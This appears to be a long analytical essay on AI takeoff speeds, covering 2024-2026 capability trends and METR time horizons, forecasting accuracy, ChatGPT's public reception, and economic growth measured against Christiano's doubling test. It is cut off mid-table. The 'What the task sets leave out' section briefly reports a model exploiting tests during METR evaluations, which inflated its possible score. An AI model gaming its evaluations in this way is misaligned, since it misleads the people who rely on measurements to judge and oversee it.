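Progress in 2026 was at least as fast as the post-2024 trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists public index scores of 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending that trend of 15 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 in November 2025, gives about 169 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was about four months ahead of the trend.

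Before that, the strongest candidate for a jump in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index put it roughly on trend. On Anthropic's index, which may include more programming tasks, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training computation, since the model cost about five times as much to use.

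Time horizons also grew quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours after METR corrected an error that had put it at 14.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). In November, METR published a larger set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

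A horizon of a working week is close to what the earlier data would have predicted. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every 131 days would have raised that to about 36 hours a year later, while doubling every 196 days, the older pace, would have raised it to only 19 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks are new, but it shows no sign that the faster trend had ended.

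### What the task sets leave out

METR's longest measurements are based on little evidence. In the January 2026 task set, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the others would take people. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under three hours to more than 12.

The way cheating is scored can affect a model's measured horizon even more than the choice of tasks. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had exploited the test. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Anyone who counted them as successes could have reported a dramatic jump, because the gap is more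 than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the post-2023 rate.

Reliability also limits what these models can do. Todd noted that Opus 4.6's horizon, before METR's correction, was about 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only about one hour at 80%. An employer who needs a task done correctly most of the time would therefore find the model much less capable than the 14-hour figure suggests. METR found, however, that the two horizons had grown at similar rates.

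Most of the tasks in both measures also have clear answers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. AI systems did worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically. The November update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that require judgment could be slower, or just as fast from a lower starting point. METR didn't have a long enough series of such tasks to tell which.

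Scores on some individual tests had also nearly reached the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games.

### Do separate technologies each level off?

Some researchers looked at the same data and expected a plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed that the apparently steady growth of time horizons came from two technologies, each following its own S-curve. Their equation is

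*h* = *γ*₁ · *b* · (1 + *γ*₂ · *r*)

where *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the contribution of reasoning and the two constants set their sizes. Both *b* and *r* depend on the release date, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Reasoning contributes nothing to models that lack it. Because the two parts multiply each other, rapid growth in reasoning can hide the fact that base models have stopped improving.

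They fitted the equation to 15 models released up to November 2025. The base curve reached its steepest point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would reach its steepest point in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened. A simpler fit with only one S-curve put the steepest point in June 2025.

The two-part equation had a mean squared error of 204 and the single S-curve 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the errors were measured in minutes, so a small proportional error on a recent model counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. The curves also had more adjustable constants than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested them on the same data they had used for fitting. They acknowledged these problems and presented the equation as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast.

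Results from 2026 count strongly against the dates they estimated. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, and the single S-curve had its turning point around June 2025. The best horizons then were between one and a half and two and a half hours on the scale they used, which implied a ceiling of about three to five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

The two-part equation held up a little longer. It was supposed to match METR's seven-month trend until July, when that trend would have given a horizon of about six hours. After the turning point in June, the reasoning part could at most double and the base part had little growth left, so the equation's ceiling was around 13 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about three times that.

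Base ability does not seem to have levelled off either. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 sets of questions without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it could answer half of the questions that take a person that long. This horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the gain may come from reasoning training, which could improve a model's immediate answers too. Still, the horizon has doubled yearly without written reasoning and much faster with it, which fits the idea that two separate improvements have been multiplying each other.

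The simplest version of the theory also has a mathematical problem. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and eventually stops. On a logarithmic graph, the slope of each S-curve only falls, so the slope of their product can only fall too, but the measured slope rose in 2024. A previously uncounted technology can explain the rise, as reasoning does in Ge and colleagues' fitted equation, but under the theory, continued growth would then always require another new technology.

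They allowed for this, saying further breakthroughs could keep growth going. One candidate is AI's own contribution to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that this contribution probably caused most of a further acceleration at Anthropic. The general theory could still be right, but it gives a useful forecast only if somebody can say in advance which technology will level off, when, and what might replace it.

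### What forecasters expected

Forecasts are another way to check for jumps. Forecasters who know the field can account for planned spending and recent research, which extrapolating a trend leaves out. If progress had jumped, even their forecasts should have been wrong soon after they made them.

In an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the best AI benchmark scores of 2025. Most of them worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

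| Test | Record before o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were good overall, with errors in both directions, but they are weaker evidence against a jump than they appear because some forecasters answered after OpenAI announced o3. Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the announcement. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on almost every test except FrontierMath, where o3 made much of the year's expected progress within days.

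The sharper acceleration that some people expected in 2025 mostly did not happen. Before writing *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

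*AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid takeoff published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Progress on time horizons was harder to grade because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. It was 66% as fast as that graph predicted and 104% as fast as a corrected graph predicted.

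The 2026 forecasts were instead too low. In January, Cotra's median forecast in Planned Obsolescence for the longest time horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about half the median within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast clearly too low. The time horizon of a working week reported in November was close to the top of her expected range. She had also predicted a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index by the end of December, and Fable 5.2 had passed that by 11 November.

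Progress was uneven across Cotra's less formal predictions. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed ten tasks and estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule and Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, but video was roughly on schedule and no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which probably favoured AI.

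An error of 30% to 50% in speed is large for someone planning a year ahead. Forecasters would make an error of this size if they extended a slightly older trend and the rate then changed. A discontinuity equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate would have made their time-horizon forecasts wrong by a factor of thousands or more.

### Verdict on the capability claim, 2024 to 2026

Reasoning models moderately support the capability claim. Of the new methods in these years, they had the best chance of breaking the trend in a field with heavy investment, and the break probably amounted to between seven and 19 months of progress. The weaker methods that led to them were also public and already useful, as Christiano would have expected. The support would be stronger if the measures covered more work that requires judgment.

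The change of rate partly supports those who doubted that progress would be gradual. Soares and Yudkowsky had asked whether AI would improve by moving up existing curves or through new systems on steeper ones. Reasoning models were new systems on a curve about twice as steep, and few people had forecast the change. It was far milder than the change Yudkowsky expected near AGI. But 26 months after o1-preview, AI was about three years ahead of its old trend, so a government that had planned around the 2023 rate would have lost much of its time to prepare without seeing any single large jump.

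## ChatGPT and the sudden growth of public attention

Public attention to AI jumped when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. The models behind it had improved in several steps over the previous two and a half years, but many people remember the release as the moment AI leapt ahead. Few people outside the AI industry noticed when the trend steepened in 2024.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

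GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued whatever text it received. If somebody told it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar instructions. OpenAI began offering access in June 2020 through an API, which lets other people's software use a model, and kept a waiting list until November 2021.

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was much better at following instructions, the default in its API. About 40 contractors had written good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that

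*P*(people prefer A to B) = *σ*(*r*_A − *r*_B)

where *σ* is the S-shaped function from the time-horizon equation. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer it about 73% of the time; with a lead of two points, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

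Christiano had helped develop this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 2017, when he and his colleagues used it on video games and simulated robots. When OpenAI applied it to language, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had taken about 15 months to increase its largest model by a similar factor between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so human feedback may have improved answers as much as a year or more of scaling on this measure. This comparison is rough, because nobody had tracked such preferences for long enough to show a trend, but it suggests that a large gain in usefulness came ten months before ChatGPT and the public hardly noticed.

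OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022. It used almost the same training method as before and added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The product changed more than the model. People could now ask follow-up questions and point out mistakes, and they needed only a free account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2023 that the underlying model had been in the API for about ten months before ChatGPT's release.

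OpenAI's models had similar test scores just before and after ChatGPT's release. Stanford University's HELM project ran several of them on part of the MMLU test. The instruction-following model from early 2022 got about 57% of the questions right, as did an update that OpenAI released two days before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own model, which developers could use from March 2023, got about 59%. The best score on the full test was then rising by about 13 points a year, so a two-point gain equaled roughly two months of progress. OpenAI later reported that GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, scored 70% on the full test. Another language model had already reached 70.7% by October 2022.

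These tests are a poor measure of how pleasant or useful a conversation is. When OpenAI later trained GPT-4 on human feedback, the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%. Similar test scores therefore rule out a large jump in knowledge or problem-solving, but not a jump in how easily people could use those abilities.

### How many people used it

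OpenAI's own staff expected ChatGPT to attract far fewer users than it did. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a press account of employees betting on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

The best-known early figure, 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), analysts at the investment bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January. They cited data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb showing about 13 million visitors a day. By early February, Similarweb's estimate was about 25 million a day. Brady (2023), in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*, reported a firmer figure of 100 million weekly users, which Altman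 announced that November. Use may have grown between January and November even though both figures are 100 million, because someone who visited once a month would count towards the January figure but usually not towards the weekly one.

| Date | Users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million in total | OpenAI executives' tweets |
| January 2023 | 100 million in the month | UBS estimate from web traffic |
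| November 2023 | 100 million a week | OpenAI announcement |
| December 2024 | 350 million | Press reports collected by Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | 500 million | Press reports collected by Epoch AI |
| Later in 2025 | Nearly 800 million a week | Public data collected by Epoch AI |

ChatGPT did not set the record for fastest-growing app, although many newspapers reported that it had. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) traced the claim to a UBS analyst who had said only that the bank could not remember an app growing so quickly. The mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. In July 2023 the social network Threads passed 100 million sign-ups in five days (VOA, *Meta's Twitter Rival Threads Overtakes ChatGPT as Fastest-Growing Platform*, 2023). Korzekwa still considered ChatGPT an outlier, particularly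 because Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release and he found none for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT also spread much faster than earlier household technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extends the historical trend for products such as telephones and microwaves to estimate that a technology introduced in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of American households and ten and a half to reach 30%. ChatGPT had weekly users equal to 10% of the American population in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. Counting from GPT-3 adds about two years, which is still well ahead of the trend. But people had to buy a telephone or a microwave, while ChatGPT was a free website they could open on devices they already owned. Its faster adoption is therefore better evidence of how easily software spreads than of a jump in AI.

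ChatGPT use kept growing long after the first surge. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes growth later that year as roughly on trend. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports sharp growth on every continent since July 2023, with the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia.

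### Searches, news and official statements

Visits to OpenAI's website rose 37-fold in two months, from 18 million in November 2022 to 304 million in December and 667 million in January, according to Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits*. Stewart (2023) found in *How popular is ChatGPT?* that American searches for OpenAI had increased about 15-fold by February. Americans searched for ChatGPT more often than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle.

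Interest in AI as a whole grew less. Worldwide searches had roughly tripled since OpenAI announced a public test of its image generator, DALL-E 2, in 2022, so ChatGPT does not account for all of the increase. For most of the previous decade, people had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. If the earlier trend was nearly flat, a threefold rise equals an enormous number of years of growth at the earlier rate, but mostly because that rate was so low.

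News coverage of ChatGPT raises the same problem in a more extreme form. Korzekwa found no articles that mentioned it before launch, so any count starts from zero, and AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity excludes such cases. Counts of how often legislatures and companies mention AI in general are more useful. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. The number of Fortune 500 earnings calls that mentioned AI rose from 266 to 394. Both increases are large for one year but much smaller than the increase in ChatGPT's users.

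Political leaders also began to speak differently about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.

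### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 and 2022 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. A separate survey from late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also arrived at 2060 for a similar question. AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, fourteen months after the previous one, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the date had moved from 2060 to 2047. By then researchers were reacting to GPT-4 and everything else that had happened since the 2022 survey, not only to ChatGPT.

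Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date became earlier by an average of 1.0 year, and for 11 of the tasks it became later. If researchers had thought AI was ten years ahead of schedule, they should have moved most of these dates several years earlier. They seem to have changed their minds more about the distant future than about the near future.

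The 13-year shift is also small compared with the effect of wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the combined forecast was 2116, about 70 years later than for every *task*, even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The 2116 date was itself 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Researchers also gave earlier dates when asked to name a year for a given probability (a 17-year wait) than when asked to give a probability for a given year (a 34-year wait). Even the longer wait was shorter than the combined 37-year wait from 2022, so the change between surveys was probably real.

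The exact dates deserve less confidence. Adamczewski (2024) explained in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to use judgment both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in the 2023 survey. Grace argued in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that bias from non-response was probably small, but she called the forecasts rough estimates. She also ran a survey in 2024 but had not published its results by late October 2025.

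In April and May 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, their median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047. These results do not show that researchers had moved their forecasts to later dates since 2023, because the survey used different people and a different question from the earlier one. Its definition of AGI covered only work that is mostly not physical, and its dates were conditional on AGI arriving this century.

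### Why surprise is weak evidence of a jump

An event can surprise people because it broke the trend, or because they had ignored the trend or expected it to slow down. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew what their model could do but underestimated how many people would want to use it.

The history of superconductors is an especially clear example of how a surprising discovery and a jump in progress can come in different years. In 1986 physicists discovered superconductivity in a ceramic, a kind of material in which few had expected it, and they won a Nobel Prize. But the ceramic worked at a temperature not far above the earlier trend. As Grace noted, the big jump in temperature came the next year, from a related material.

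Forecasters also continued to underestimate AI after ChatGPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was roughly on trend by other measures.

### A threshold of usability

ChatGPT's sudden popularity could have come from a gradual improvement, much as aeroplanes suddenly became the faster way to cross the Atlantic once they could fly far enough. Suppose people keep using a chatbot only if at least four of its first five answers are useful. Raising the share of useful answers from 60% to 80% would then raise the share of people who keep using it from about 34% to about 74%.

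Word of mouth can make the change even sharper. If each new user brings in an average of 0.9 others, 1,000 initial users lead to about 10,000 users in total and the growth stops. If each brings in 1.1, the number keeps growing until most interested people have joined. A small improvement in a chatbot's answers could raise this average from below 1 to above 1. These numbers are illustrative, but ChatGPT's growth without advertising suggests that recommendations mattered a great deal.

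A weakness of the comparison with aeroplanes is that the chat format and free access arrived all at once. Nobody gave the public a free chatbot based on OpenAI's early 2022 model, so it is hard to say how much of the jump in attention came from better answers. If such a chatbot would have been nearly as popular, the timing of the jump depended on a product decision, and it could have happened months earlier. Both explanations fit the test scores better than a sudden leap in ability does.

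Observers could not forecast ChatGPT's popularity the way they could have predicted the transatlantic flight record, by tracking the range of aircraft. Nobody knew how good a chatbot had to be before millions of people would want one. Threshold effects like this are hard to predict even when researchers can measure the underlying progress.

### Was everyone "freaking out"?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano wrote that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out". This prediction is about the years just before such a system, so it is consistent with attention arriving in a single burst well before then. The burst that followed ChatGPT does count against a stronger assumption that is easy to draw from the gradual view, that public and government attention will grow as AI gets better. GPT-3 had been available for more than two years, and instruction-following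 models for most of 2022, before most people noticed.

Yudkowsky had warned that responses could be abrupt. He thought that a smaller attack a year before those of 11 September 2001 would not have received a proportionate share of the headlines. He also doubted that alarm would lead to useful action. He replied to Christiano that people were freaking out about Covid, while American regulators kept to their "leisurely pace" and rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves.

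Polls since then have found concern but not much panic. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The share rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. Concern jumped a few months after use did, then levelled off while AI continued to improve.

By 2026 experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact, but the public's had hardly changed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a seven, electricity is an eight and the rise of humans is a ten. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The public's average rating thus put AI closer to credit cards than to electricity.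 Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

Politicians have paid steady attention to AI, but they have not consistently tightened or loosened regulation. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In the United States, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. World leaders met again in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The American and British governments declined to sign the final declaration in Paris. AI also became an election issue. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. The fund opposed strict regulation, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that the world's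 attention to AI would not necessarily slow it down.

### Verdict on the capability claim, ChatGPT

ChatGPT weakly supports the claim that AI capabilities would improve gradually. Its test scores were within a few months of the earlier trend, and OpenAI had already offered similar models through its API. The support is weak because there were hardly any good measures of conversational usefulness before 2022, and InstructGPT may have made models more useful in conversation than any exam would show.

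The jump in attention mainly reflected how people responded to a product, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that AI capabilities would improve gradually. It does weaken one practical reason for finding gradual progress reassuring, which is that it gives governments time to prepare. They can prepare only if they notice the progress, and most of them noticed after a popular free product appeared, more than two years after the technology had become available.

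## Whether AI's effects have shown in the economy first

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by 2025, and AI products have clearly begun to bring in a lot of money, but world output is still growing at about its usual rate.

### The doubling test

If output grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, the number of years it takes to double is

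*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

| Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | About 23 years |
| 9.1% | 8 years |
| 18.9% | 4 years |
| 41.4% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins, so whether Christiano's prediction holds depends on how quickly growth speeds up. Suppose the growth rate doubles every year until it reaches 100%. Growth in the four years before that would be about 6%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, so output would more than double and Christiano would be right. If the growth rate tripled every year instead, output would rise by only about 55% over those four years, and he would be wrong even though growth had sped up steadily.

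*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a similar problem. AI starts as such a small share of the economy that it could grow very quickly for years without much effect on the total. By the time the total changed noticeably, AI might be about to dominate the economy.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1, let AI output be *a*, and suppose AI output multiplies by *k* every year. The total doubles within a year once

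*ka* + 1 = 2(*a* + 1), or *a* = 1/(*k* − 2)

If AI output triples every year, total output starts to double within a year once AI output equals human output. Over the previous four years, AI would have grown from almost nothing to half of the economy, so total output would have almost doubled. Ordinary growth in human output would be just enough to complete the doubling. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people do. Total output would have risen by only about 50% in the previous four years, so the prediction would fail.

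When he wrote this reply, Christiano thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year. He still expected a slower takeoff than the model implied, partly because people and AI produce more together than they would separately. His opponent thought this effect would be too small to matter. When he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had given his prediction a 30% chance of failing, and he now raised that to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary, with less than 10% on a more abrupt change.

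### Has growth broken the pattern before?

Christiano's prediction has a general form, which is that output never doubles in *n* years unless it has already doubled in 4*n* years or less. For AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), researchers compared this rule with estimates of world output going back to prehistory. They found two apparent exceptions:

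- World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.
- It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there was probably no earlier doubling within 24,000 years. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The years after 1300 were nearly a third exception to the rule. Output doubled within 300 years, though it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. The rule held because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before declining for a century.

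The Industrial Revolution also followed the rule, which supports Christiano because it is the most recent large acceleration and the one with the best data. However, the earlier of the two exceptions coincides with the beginning of farming, one of the few changes in history as large as the one he was trying to predict. The estimates for that period are very sparse, so the exception shows only that a sudden acceleration may have happened once.

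### World output and the boom in building AI

World output was growing at an ordinary rate in 2026. In its October forecasts, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. At 3.1% a year, output takes almost 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would require a growth rate about six times as high.

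AI did affect these numbers. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the IMF raised its 2026 forecast by 0.1 percentage points because countries that gained from the AI investment boom made up for those hurt by the conflict in the Middle East. But this gain came from building AI, and a new data centre counts as output in the year a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. The IMF said AI had boosted demand so far, but it was not yet clear whether AI would also raise productivity.

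AI's share of American growth depends on whether one subtracts imported equipment. If a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and imports $6 billion of the equipment, the project adds only $4 billion to American output. The other $6 billion counts towards the output of the countries that made the equipment. This is one reason the IMF expected South Korea, which exports memory chips, to grow by 3.3% in 2026, faster than the United States at 2.3%. The IMF attributed American growth to several causes, including technology investment (after subtracting imports), consumer spending and government policy.

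Sales of AI are easier to compare with growth. The yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about $100 billion during 2026. American output is roughly $30 trillion, so growth of 2.3% adds about $700 billion. Even if all the new revenue were extra American output, it would account for only about a seventh of that growth. The direct share must be smaller, because both companies also sell abroad and much of their revenue comes from other businesses. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and produces the same work as before, national output doesn't change, because the money has only moved from one company to another.

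Christiano's test counts growth from building AI as well as growth from using it. He would still be right if the world doubled its output in four years just by making chips, power stations and data centres. In 2021 he expected much of the early growth to come from industries like these. Productivity and adoption are better evidence of whether AI is doing useful work across the economy.

### Productivity and adoption

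American productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is about 0.9% in three months. In manufacturing the annual rate was only 0.3%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

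It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from AI. The official release gave no causes. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reported that productivity had grown consistently since the pandemic, so the growth began before most businesses had tried a language model. Companies were also hiring few people. Even if AI caused all of the 2.1%, that would be far below the growth Christiano predicted.

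Only a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

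These numbers limit how much AI could have raised output so far. If AI made the 16% of workers who use it daily 10% more productive, and they were otherwise typical, total output would rise by 1.6%. Growth would then return to its old rate unless more people used AI or the tools improved. For these workers alone to double total output, each would have to produce about seven times as much as before.

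Using AI also doesn't guarantee a profit. McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Competition could explain part of this, since companies that cut costs may have to pass the savings on to customers. But this share should have been rising if AI were already transforming most companies that used it.

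### Revenue

AI companies' revenue grew much faster than output or productivity. These companies usually measure revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) added up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic and found that the two companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

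| Period | Growth in combined run rate | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 3-fold | Under $7.5 billion |
| 2025 | More than 4-fold | $30 billion |
| January to August 2026 | 3.5-fold | $105 billion |
| August to November 2026 | About 1.25-fold | About $131 billion |

The last row combines two EconoTimes reports. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic's figure from an official filing. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's figure had not changed in two months and that the company's quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.

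Growth therefore slowed in the autumn. If both companies kept growing at their August-to-November rate, their revenue would rise about 2.4-fold in a year, compared with more than fourfold in 2025. Anthropic had also warned investors that its growth might slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A few months of data are not enough to establish a new trend, especially since the same filing showed a large rise in one month.

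Reported run rates can also be wrong. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $70 billion to $50 billion. Anyone who relied on the earlier figure would have wrongly inferred a burst of growth.

In their 2021 conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed betting on the shape of such a curve. Christiano expected revenue from OpenAI's coding model Codex to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wondered whether he should win if the revenue looked "jumpier", but they never agreed on terms. The two companies' combined revenue has grown fairly steadily, as Christiano expected, but far faster than he predicted. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives only $320 million in 2026. His forecast covered only programming, but he would be right about the amount only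 if programming made up less than 0.3% of the two companies' revenue.

### How far revenue is from doubling the economy

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Growth of 18.9% would add about $22.7 trillion to world output in a year. Their revenue would have to grow about 174-fold in the next year to supply all of that increase.

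A steadier path is easier to imagine. The table shows how large AI revenue would have to be at the start of a year in which it grew by $22.7 trillion, and how long revenue would take to reach that level from $131 billion. For simplicity, the table ignores ordinary growth and treats each dollar of revenue as a dollar of new output.

| Yearly growth in AI revenue | Revenue needed at the start of the year | Time to reach it |
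|---|---|---|
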